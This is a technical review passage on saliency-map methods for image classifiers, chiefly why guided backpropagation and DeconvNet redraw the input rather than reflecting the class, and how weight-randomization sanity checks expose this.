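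Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method by comparing its maps with the correct answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but it isn't possible for a real classifier, because nobody knows the correct map. PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up, so that the same position has a similar meaning in each. Brain scans taken from a standard view meet this condition, but Gjølbye and colleagues warn that it may fail for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

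## Why the maps recover the image (2018)

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that the forward masks and pooling switches determine most of a DeconvNet or guided backpropagation map, but this doesn't explain why the maps look so much like the photograph. Nie and colleagues offered an explanation at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They showed that in a network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it starts from. In a trained network, they argued, it returns the image without the patches that the convolutional layers have filtered out. They called this partial image recovery. DeconvNet behaves in much the same way if the network has max-pooling.

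The usual justification for these maps treats the network as roughly linear near the image, so that a map shows the weights the network has learned. But all three methods coincide for a linear model, so this account can't explain why their maps look so different. It also implies that a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, should produce a map of noise, yet guided backpropagation still draws a recognizable cat. Nie and colleagues therefore started with random weights and analysed a small model that has both a forward mask and a backward ReLU.

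### A random network with one convolutional layer

The model has an input, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a dense layer that puts out the class scores. Nie and colleagues count the input as a layer and call this a three-layer network. The image $x$ is a list of pixel values, scaled to length 1. The convolutional layer has $N$ filters $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(N)}$ with $p$ weights each, and it applies every filter at $J$ positions. At position $j$ the filter meets the patch $y^{(j)}=D_jx$, where $D_j$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that cuts the patch out of the image. The score of class $k$ is

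$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)\top}y^{(j)}\big)$$

The dense-layer weight $V_{ij,k}$, called a top weight, connects filter $i$ at position $j$ to class $k$. The network has no biases. All filter weights and top weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

Lemma 1 of the paper gives one formula for all three methods:

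$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{j=1}^{J}D_j^\top\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(V_{ij,k})\,\tilde w^{(i,j)}$$

This is the chain rule with the modified ReLU steps written in. The backward signal that arrives at each ReLU is the top weight $V_{ij,k}$, so the backward ReLU acts on that weight. For DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, $h$ sets negative top weights to zero, while for the plain gradient it leaves them unchanged. The forward mask acts on the filters. For the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, $\tilde w^{(i,j)}$ is the filter if it was active on patch $j$ and zero otherwise. For DeconvNet it is always the filter. The matrix $D_j^\top$ puts each result back in its place in the image, and $Z_k$ rescales the map for display.

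All three methods thus build the map one patch at a time, as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. The class affects the map only through the top-layer weights, and the image affects it only by determining which filters are active. In this model DeconvNet does not use which filters are active, so its map does not depend on the image.

### How the photograph reappears

Theorem 1 states that if the number of filters is large enough, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input, $s_k(x)\approx x$. The proof considers one patch at a time. With many filters, the sum over $i$ is close to $N$ times the average term. Because the top weights and the filters are independent of each other, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

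$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\,\tilde w^{(i,j)}\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w^{(i,j)}\big]$$

The average top weight is zero, since positive and negative draws are equally likely. The backward ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which raises the average to $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. This average is the same for every class and every position, which is why the class has almost no effect on the map. Each class still keeps a different random half of the filters, but with hundreds of filters, one random half has nearly the same average as another.

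The average of the active filters points along the patch. A normal distribution with equal variances looks the same from every direction, so one can rotate the axes until one of them lies along the patch. A filter is active exactly when its component on that axis is positive. The other components have no effect on whether it is active, and they average to zero. The component along the patch averages $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and so

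$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w^{(i,j)}\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y^{(j)}}{\lVert y^{(j)}\rVert}$$

For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values $(12,5)$ and there are eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. Four of them have a positive product with the patch: $(1,0)$, $(0.71,0.71)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. Their sum, $(2.41,1)$, points in almost exactly the same direction as $(12,5)$. The sum therefore closely reproduces the patch up to scale, although none of the four filters resembles it particularly well.

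How closely the map copies the patch depends on the top weights. Suppose class A gives the four active filters the top weights $(1,-1,2,-2)$ and class B gives them $(-2,1,-1,2)$. Guided backpropagation keeps the positive ones and returns $(1,2)$ for class A and $(2.12,-0.71)$ for class B. With only four active filters, the map depends on the class, and neither map is a good copy of the patch. Averaged over many random draws of the top weights, the map is proportional to $(2.41,1)$ for every class. As the number of filters $N$ grows, the part of the map along the patch grows in proportion to $N$ and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt N$, so halving the relative error takes four times as many filters.

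### What happens to brightness

Putting the two averages together gives

$$s_k(x)\approx\frac{N c^2}{2\pi Z_k}\sum_{j=1}^{J}D_j^\top\,\frac{y^{(j)}}{\lVert y^{(j)}\rVert}$$

This still differs from the image because the formula divides each patch by its own length. The two-pixel patch $(24,10)$ is twice as bright as $(12,5)$, but it activates the same four filters and produces the same $(2.41,1)$. A faint patch therefore comes out as strong as a bright one. The formula preserves the pattern inside each patch and the contrast at a border between a dark and a bright region, because some patches cover both sides of the border. Differences in brightness between distant parts of the photograph mostly disappear.

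Getting from this sum to $s_k(x)\approx x$ takes two more approximations. The patches must have roughly equal lengths, so that dividing by them only rescales the whole map. Every pixel must also lie in about the same number of patches, so that adding up the overlapping patches weights all parts of the image roughly equally. Pixels near the edge violate the second condition slightly, and real photographs, with their plain skies and busy foregrounds, can violate the first by a wide margin. The theorem is therefore better read as a claim that the map redraws the image's local structure than as a claim that it reproduces every pixel value. In the current version of their paper, Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem.

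### Why the plain gradient gives noise

Theorem 2 covers the plain gradient and DeconvNet in the same random network. With many filters, both maps are approximately random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. The reason is that one of the two averages vanishes in each case:

| Method | Average top weight | Average filter | Result for a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | along the patch | noise |
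| DeconvNet | about $0.4c$ | 0 | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | about $0.4c$ | along the patch | the patch |

The plain gradient adds up the same active filters as guided backpropagation, but with positive and negative weights that cancel on average. DeconvNet uses positive weights but adds up all the filters, active or not, and the filters cancel each other. Recovering the image requires both the forward mask, which selects the active filters, and the backward ReLU, which keeps the weights positive.

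The plain gradient of an untrained network should look like noise, because it is the derivative of a random function. The maps for two classes are unrelated noise, so they differ greatly even though the network has not learned either class. The theorem explains why guided backpropagation produces a cleaner picture than the gradient, and the explanation does not depend on it finding more relevant pixels.

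### Small filters

The number of filters needed depends mostly on their size. For a single patch, the filters serve as random draws for estimating an average vector with $p$ entries. Nie and colleagues take the required number of draws from *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017), which studies this problem for general distributions. An error below $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, ignoring slowly varying factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires about $27/0.01=2{,}700$ filters. Nie and colleagues give this as at most $O(10^3)$ and conclude that the maps should be readable in most convolutional networks.

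That conclusion goes further than the estimate supports. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 64 filters, for which the same formula gives an error of about 0.65, while the average being estimated has a length of only 0.4 if $c=1$. However, the estimate considers a single patch, and patches in a convolutional layer overlap. With 3 by 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, each pixel lies in nine patches, and much of the error cancels when the map adds them up. The estimate is also an upper bound, so fewer filters may be enough.

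In a dense layer, the "patch" is the entire image, so for a photograph with 150,528 numbers the formula gives about 15 million hidden units. Nie and colleagues tested this contrast with two random networks and a photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and the dense network had 4,096 hidden units. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat in the convolutional network and noise in the dense one. The plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise in both, as Theorem 2 predicts for the convolutional case.

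They then varied the size of the networks. The cat became clearer each time they increased the number of filters in the convolutional network, from 8 to 16, 32 and 64. For the dense network, they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the computation manageable, and tried 5,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 70,000 hidden units. The picture also improved with more units, but even with 70,000 it was worse than the convolutional network's picture with 64 filters.

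This comparison favours the convolutional network more than it appears to from the two numbers, because each of the 64 filters works at roughly 12,000 positions. The convolutional layer therefore has more than 700,000 hidden units, about ten times as many as the largest dense layer. The experiment does show that a few small filters, reused across an image, can recover it. The 64 filters contain 9,408 weights, while the dense layer with 70,000 units has about 860 million.

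### Max-pooling and DeconvNet

The pictures that made DeconvNet popular were not noise, which seems to contradict Theorem 2. Max-pooling explains the difference. Suppose a filter's outputs at the four positions of a 2 by 2 block are $1.2$, $-0.3$, $0.4$ and $-2$ before the ReLU. The ReLU turns them into $1.2$, $0$, $0.4$ and $0$, and the max-pooling switch records the first position. On the way back, DeconvNet sends the signal only to that position, where the filter was active. The switch therefore has the same effect as the forward mask, so DeconvNet adds up active filters, as guided backpropagation does.

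Nie and colleagues argue that, for a suitable block size, max-pooling very probably selects a unit exactly when that unit was active. They acknowledge that pooling can still pass over an active unit, such as the one with $0.4$ in the example, or select an inactive one if the filter was inactive at all four positions. Adding filters does not remove these errors, so in theory DeconvNet can never recover the image perfectly. Nie and colleagues suggest that this might explain the texture-like artefacts in its maps.

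They tested the argument by adding a max-pooling layer to their random convolutional network. The DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognizable cat, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps behaved as before. The result also explains why Springenberg and colleagues had trouble with DeconvNet in a network without pooling, where the backward pass carried no information about which filters had been active.

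### Deeper random networks

In a network with more layers, Lemma 1 still holds if one replaces the top weights with the backward signal that reaches the first layer's ReLUs. According to Proposition 1, this signal in a random network is also approximately a set of independent normal variables with mean zero. If so, it has the same statistics as the top weights in the small network, and adding layers does not change the result.

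The proof follows the signal down through one layer. The signal at a lower unit $q$ is a sum over all the units $t$ in the layer above:

$$\hat V_q\approx\sum_t \Gamma_{q,t}\;b_t\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat V_t)$$

Here $\Gamma_{q,t}$ is the weight between the two units, and $b_t$ is 1 if the upper unit was active and 0 otherwise. Whether unit $t$ was active depends on thousands of weights, so Nie and colleagues neglect the influence of $\Gamma_{q,t}$ on $b_t$ and treat the two as independent. The sum then has many terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

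The neglected influence matters because the recovery in the first layer depends on a similar effect. Active filters lean towards the patch that activated them, and for the same reason the weights into an active second-layer unit lean towards the first layer's outputs. Under guided backpropagation, first-layer units that were more active therefore receive a larger signal from above, on average. Each weight leans only slightly, but the effect adds up over all the units in the second layer, and if the two layers are about equally wide, the total is not much smaller than the random part of the signal.

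This makes Proposition 1 doubtful for guided backpropagation, but it strengthens the conclusion. If each filter's weight in the sum were exactly proportional to its activation, the average for a patch would be proportional to $y^{(j)}$ rather than to $y^{(j)}$ divided by its length, so the map would keep brightness differences between patches. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend Theorem 1 to any random weights that have mean zero and favour no direction. They treat the dependence between layers in a separate theorem, which assumes that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

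Nie and colleagues also ran the three methods on VGG-16 with random weights. The plain gradient again gave noise, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph, including its fine details. With trained weights, much of the background was missing from their maps.

### Dead zones in trained networks

The theorems require filters that point in all directions equally, so they do not apply to trained networks. Trained filters occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches. As a result, some patches have a negative dot product with every filter, and the ReLU removes them. Nie and colleagues call the region containing these patches the dead zone.

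Suppose a layer has only the filters $(2,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which respond to a bright pixel with a darker one to its right. For the patch $(1,3)$ the products are $-1$ and $-2$, so both filters are inactive and the map is blank there. For the patch $(3,1)$ the products are 5 and 2, so both filters are active and the map shows their sum, $(3,-2)$. This is a step from bright to dark, where the photograph has two bright pixels of different strength. Trained first-layer filters often respond to edges, which would explain why the maps of trained networks look like line drawings and the maps of random networks look like photographs.

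A patch appears in the map only if a path of active units also connects it to the class score through the later layers. The trained weights determine which patches have such a path, so background that activates the first layer can still be missing from the map if no units in later layers respond to it.

This filtering depends on the photograph and the weights, but Nie and colleagues also needed to show that it does not depend on the class. Here they reasoned from VGG-16's first dense layer, fc1, which has 4,096 units. They wrote the map for class $k$ as a weighted sum of 4,096 maps, one for each fc1 unit $m$:

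$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{m}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat V_{m,k}\big)\;\frac{\partial \tilde o_m}{\partial x}\;\approx\;F_{\mathrm{conv}}(x)$$

The derivative stands for the map produced by starting the modified backward pass from unit $m$, and $\hat V_{m,k}$ is the signal that class $k$ sends to that unit. Nie and colleagues assumed that all units have roughly the same map, $F_{\mathrm{conv}}(x)$, which depends only on the convolutional layers. If three units receive the signals $(2,-1,0.5)$ from class A and $(-1,3,1)$ from class B, the positive signals add up to 2.5 and 4, so the maps are $2.5\,F_{\mathrm{conv}}(x)$ and $4\,F_{\mathrm{conv}}(x)$, which are identical after rescaling.

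This step is an approximation, not a theorem. Nie and colleagues support it with histograms of the weights feeding two fc1 units, numbers 26 and 44, which they picked at random. The two histograms are similar, but a histogram shows only how often each weight value occurs, not which input it belongs to. The weights $(3,-1,0)$ and $(0,3,-1)$ have the same histogram, though one unit depends mainly on the first input and the other on the second. Two units with similar histograms could therefore have quite different maps. Nie and colleagues also give no bound on the error, and they compare only two of the 4,096 units.

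Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) describe their results in *When Explanations Lie* as consistent with this analysis, but they attribute the failure of relevance propagation to a different mechanism.

### Networks with partly trained weights

A more direct test of the fc1 step is to replace the dense layers and see whether the map changes. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer, left all later layers random, and drew guided backpropagation maps of the cat.

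With trained weights in only the first convolutional layer, the map still showed most of the photograph. More patches disappeared as the trained part grew to include the fifth and then the eleventh of the thirteen convolutional layers. At that point, the last two convolutional layers and all three dense layers were still random, yet the map looked nearly the same as the one from the fully trained network. Random dense layers produce meaningless class scores, so a map that looks nearly the same with random or trained dense layers can't show why the network chose a class. This is much better evidence for the fc1 step than the histograms are.

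In a second series, they kept all the trained weights except those of one layer, which they made random:

| Random layer | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| Fifth convolutional layer | Clean, with much of the background |
| Eleventh convolutional layer | Clean, without the background |

The map changed more when the random layer was earlier in the network. Lemma 1 suggests that this is because every map is a sum of first-layer filters. These filters determine the patterns that make up the map, while later layers only set how strongly each filter contributes at each position. The appearance of a guided backpropagation map therefore depends most on the layers furthest from the output.

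Nie and colleagues judged these maps by eye. They repeated both series on further photographs and reported the same pattern.

Nie and colleagues also compared the trained network's guided backpropagation maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked every change in brightness from left to right, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background. The map therefore contains some information about the trained network, namely which patches its convolutional layers respond to. They wrote that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Their evidence supports this for the choice between classes, but the claim would be too strong if applied to everything the network has learned.

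The results were broadly similar in ResNet-50, a network whose skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. The maps also had grid-like textures, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attributed to the skip connections but did not analyse further.

### Maps for two classes and for an altered panda

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet test set. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each class and computed the L2 distance between the two maps. They did this for the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, in both a VGG-16 with random weights and a trained one. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

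The small distances are more informative than the large distance for the plain gradient. They confirm on a large sample what earlier researchers had seen in a few pictures. The plain gradient's distance was also large in the random network, where the classes mean nothing and the maps are noise. Two unrelated noise maps are always far apart, so a large distance alone can't show that the gradient marks the right pixels for each class.

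The last experiment changed the image instead of the class. Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small, fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The altered photograph still looked like a panda, but the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The researchers reasoned that a class-sensitive map should change drastically, because the predicted class and the ReLU states had both changed, while a method that redraws its input should return nearly the same picture. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

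The result for the two modified methods is consistent with image recovery. It also shows a practical danger, because a user looking at the guided backpropagation map of the altered photograph would see a clean drawing of a panda and no sign that the network had classified the photograph as a hat. For the plain gradient, the experiment lacks a control. Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients fluctuate even under tiny shifts of an image, so the map might have changed as much after a random alteration of the same size that did not change the classification from panda. Nie and colleagues did not report this comparison, which would separate sensitivity to the class from sensitivity to any small change.

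## Randomizing the weights as a test of explanations (2018)

Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights and judged by eye how much its saliency maps changed. In the same year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, NeurIPS) turned this comparison into a quantitative test and applied it to a wider range of methods. Anyone can apply the test to a new method without a theory of how it produces its maps.

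The reasoning is that a map can't reflect what a network has learned if it stays the same when random numbers replace the weights. The plain gradient of a linear model equals its weights, so it always changes with them.

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with results from data randomized to remove the relationship under study. They also noted that every explanation method is insensitive to some changes to the model or the data, and that whether this matters depends on the task.

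### The tests

Cascading randomization starts from a trained network and gives random weights to the top layer, which outputs the class scores. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random, making a new map at each step. Independent randomization randomizes only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

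For their smaller networks, Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results. Wang and colleagues mention shuffling a layer's trained weights instead, which preserves their overall distribution.

The data randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images instead of randomizing the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing the labels, so its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. If a method gave the same maps for both networks, they argued, it could not explain the relation between images and labels, such as that between CT scans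 and diagnoses.

| Network | Data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, a deep convolutional network | ImageNet | Weights, in 17 blocks |
| Small network with two convolutional layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Weights and labels |
| Network with dense layers only | MNIST and Fashion MNIST | Weights and labels |
| Inception v4 | X-rays for estimating children's bone age | All weights at once |

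The main comparison covered the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, with SmoothGrad versions of some of them. It did not include DeconvNet.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, with and without absolute values. For ImageNet they also used SSIM and a comparison of histograms of gradients (HOG). The gradients in HOG are changes in brightness across a picture, not derivatives of the network. HOG records their directions within each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, and so compares the outlines in two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared pairs of unrelated random masks. Every measure was close to zero, and the highest value was 0.078, for HOG.

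### Which maps changed

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in the cascade, however much of the network they randomized, for any of the architectures or data sets. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps almost the same. For one of the bone-age X-rays, the guided backpropagation map from the trained Inception v4 was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights.

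"No change" is probably too strong. Nie and colleagues had found that the map became blurry when they randomized VGG-16's first convolutional layer, and that the map from a fully random network recovered background that the trained network's map left out. The two groups used different networks, which may partly explain the disagreement. Elsewhere in their paper, Adebayo and colleagues use the milder phrase "minimal sensitivity".

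The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in the cascade, so both methods passed. But the evidence for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the SSIM between its original and randomized maps stayed high, close to the values for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM sets negative regions to zero, and SSIM gives two blank patches a perfect score of 1. The paper plots the similarity results as curves, so the exact differences are hard to state.

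The test with shuffled labels divided the methods in a similar way. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly in this test, but for a picture of the digit 0 they still gave positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

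*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to the weights. This suggests that the failures come from the modified ReLU rule. The paper also notes that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which could explain part of the change in the maps that pass the tests.

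### Maps multiplied by the input

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave contradictory results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many blocks of Inception v3, the maps still showed the outline of a bird in an ImageNet photograph, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values showed a clear similarity to the original map. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

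A row of six pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is a bright stroke on a black background:

| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 9, 8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 8, 0, 0) |
| Gradient | (3, −1, 2, −2, 1, −3) | (−1, 2, −3, 3, −2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 18, −16, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −27, 24, 0, 0) |

The black pixels get zero whatever the network has learned. After taking absolute values and scaling, both products become $(0,0,1,0.89,0,0)$, so the two maps look identical. If the signs are kept, their rank correlation is −1. In a real network the random signs agree about as often as they disagree, so the correlation is close to zero.

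To check this explanation, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet photograph by two unrelated random vectors. The two products were still similar because the photograph dominated them. They concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the input might mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise. The effect was strongest for MNIST, where the background is zero. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found that, with gradient times input, the shape of a handwritten 3 remained visible even when the network had learned from random labels.

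So whether these methods pass the test depends on how one displays and compares their maps. A reader who sees only absolute values can't tell the trained network's map from the random network's, even though their signs differ.

### Edge detectors and a network with one filter

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output by SSIM, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. In another comparison, the researchers set everything in a photograph except the edges to zero. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps of the altered photograph looked much like those of the original, which suggests that these maps mostly reflect edges.

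Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, because a viewer who already believes the network recognized the bird will take an outline of the bird as the reason it did. Guided backpropagation does not act exactly like an edge detector, however, since it left out some of the background when Nie and colleagues compared the two.

To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a score $f$ that adds up all the outputs:

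$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

$a$ is 1 at positions where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. In a uniform region, either all nine are active or none are, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, some positions may be active and others not, which changes the value.

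For example, suppose a filter computes twice a pixel minus its right neighbour. On the row $(1,1,1,1,5,5,5,5)$ its outputs are $(1,1,1,-3,5,5,5)$, so it is inactive only where the row jumps from 1 to 5. The gradients of the six inner pixels are $(1,1,-1,2,1,1)$, so the map marks the edge but gives the dark and bright regions the same value. A filter that computes twice the right neighbour minus the pixel is active everywhere on this row, so its gradient is 1 at every inner pixel and the edge disappears. The weights therefore determine which edges appear.

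This model doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails the test and the plain gradient passes, because the two methods give exactly the same map here. The score is a plain sum, so the backward signal arriving at every ReLU is 1 and the backward ReLU removes nothing. The maps differ only when some of the backward signals are negative, as in the random network that Nie and colleagues analysed.

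Adebayo and colleagues noted that in a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient is white noise, while integrated gradients gives a noisy version of the input. They left out guided backpropagation because they considered it undefined for linear models. But without ReLUs it is the same as the plain gradient, so it would pass the test.

### What a pass or a failure means

A map that fails the test doesn't help with tasks that depend on what the network has learned, but it may still depend on the architecture. Untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from an image, so their structure alone contains some useful assumptions about images. Adebayo and colleagues therefore allowed that a map that ignores the weights could be useful where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

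Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for explaining a trained network. For example, if every plain gradient map were mirrored from left to right, the mirrored maps would change with the weights as much as the originals do and so would pass, but they would mark the wrong side of the image. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests to rule out methods for particular tasks. Critics have since questioned the choice of task too, and on the tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well.

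The test measures parameter sensitivity, but explaining why a network preferred "dog" to "cat" requires class sensitivity. The two are linked through the last-layer weights $w_c$, the only part of the backward pass that depends on the class. Explaining a different class replaces $w_c$ with another column of trained weights, while the first step of the cascade replaces it with random numbers. Both changes leave the lower layers and the forward masks as they were.

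If a random draw in the five-unit network replaced class A's weights with class B's, the first step of the cascade would compare the maps for classes A and B. For guided backpropagation, these maps are identical after scaling. A method that ignores the last-layer weights therefore fails the first step and gives every class the same map.

The later steps reveal less about the class because they also change the forward pass. For example, a method that adds up all the feature maps of the last convolutional layer would produce the same map for every class, yet that map would change greatly once the randomization reached the convolutional layers. Someone who looked only at the fully random network would call this method sensitive, but the first step would show that it ignores the class.

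Failing at the first step does not prove that a method ignores the class. Guided Grad-CAM can distinguish a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but its maps hardly changed in the cascade. This may be partly because of the photographs used. Adebayo and colleagues show results for a bird, a dog and corn, and when a picture has one main object, even a randomly weighted Grad-CAM map may fall largely on it. Multiplying that map by the guided backpropagation map would then give nearly the same result as before. Photographs with two objects would better test whether the last layer matters.

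### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They examined three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and made maps for both the class and the position of the box. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of both methods on each detector.

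They randomized the weights from the last layers down and measured SSIM. They also scored the maps of the fully random detector by eye on six criteria, such as whether a map looked like the output of an edge detector or contained artefacts. A higher score, out of a maximum of 7, means the map was more sensitive to the weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
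| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the methods they were based on. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the model than on the explanation method. The evidence for this is weak, since each score summarizes a visual judgement of only 15 detections. EfficientDet-D0 also contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient there, as the researchers point out, and its top score gives no information about the backward ReLU. In Faster R-CNN, where the methods did differ, guided backpropagation scored much worse.

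The Faster R-CNN maps also show a problem with SSIM. Once the weights were random, the maps had a checkerboard pattern, and guided backpropagation got a fairly high SSIM score because the grids resembled each other, not because the maps preserved the picture of the object. Padmanabhan and colleagues state that all the methods pass the test for detectors, although their figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

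### Guided backpropagation in use since the tests

The tests are now a standard part of evaluating explanations, and Wang and colleagues gave them their own section in a 2024 review. Researchers in applied fields still use guided backpropagation, however. In November 2025, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues used it in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, a study of a heart condition in which an extra electrical pathway connects the upper and lower chambers. Their network identified which of 24 regions of the heart contained the pathway with about 95% accuracy. They trained and tested it on 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms, all from a computer model of one person's heart.

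Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledged that guided backpropagation does not focus on any particular class. They based their main analysis on Guided Grad-CAM, which they expected to combine fine detail with class sensitivity. They ranked the twelve ECG leads by each lead's share of the total absolute value in the maps, and lead V2 came first.

The maps were justified by their agreement with medical knowledge. They highlighted the QRS complex (the sharp deflection produced when the heart's lower chambers activate) and the delta wave (a sign of the extra pathway). The expert who had generated the data inspected the maps, and an earlier study had also found V2 to be the most sensitive lead.

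This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had cut each recording to the 200 milliseconds around the QRS complex, so the maps could highlight little else. The earlier study used the same simulated recordings and had found that the signal itself varied most in V2, so a map that only redrew the strongest deflections might also rank V2 highly. Comparing the maps with those of a randomly weighted network would have helped to show whether they reflected what the network had learned or only the shape of the signal, but the main text reports no such comparison. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation was also less necessary than usual, because the network keeps its full resolution and Grad-CAM already gave one value for every lead and time step.

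Ragonesi and colleagues write that no formal framework exists for validating the physiological meaning of saliency maps like theirs, and that clinical experts must evaluate them. An expert can judge whether a highlighted feature makes medical sense, but not whether the network used it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) proposed a checklist of ten things that studies should report when they use attribution methods. One item is the result of at least one of the two randomization tests. Under the same item, a method largely insensitive to the weights should not, by itself, support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

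Sarpong and Commey base this on the results of Adebayo and colleagues, which they describe as an empirical finding, not a theorem. The inference is sound for claims about what a network has learned, but they summarize the evidence inaccurately. They credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that DeconvNet fails, which that study did not test. The evidence from Nie and colleagues would have supported the claim for networks with max-pooling. They also list gradient times input and integrated gradients as passing, without mentioning that the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions.

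Under another checklist item, researchers state whether they display signed or absolute values, which would at least make that problem visible. They also state which class score a map explains, but the checklist does not include making a map for a second class. Researchers could therefore follow all ten items without finding out whether their maps depend on the class.

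## Why relevance propagation also loses the class (2020)

Adebayo and colleagues found that maps made with a backward ReLU barely change when random numbers replace a network's weights, but their main comparison left out layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In *When Explanations Lie*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, Sixt and colleagues tested LRP in its common settings, along with deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad. All of these methods produced maps that hardly depended on the weights of the network's later layers. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT produced maps that did depend on those weights.

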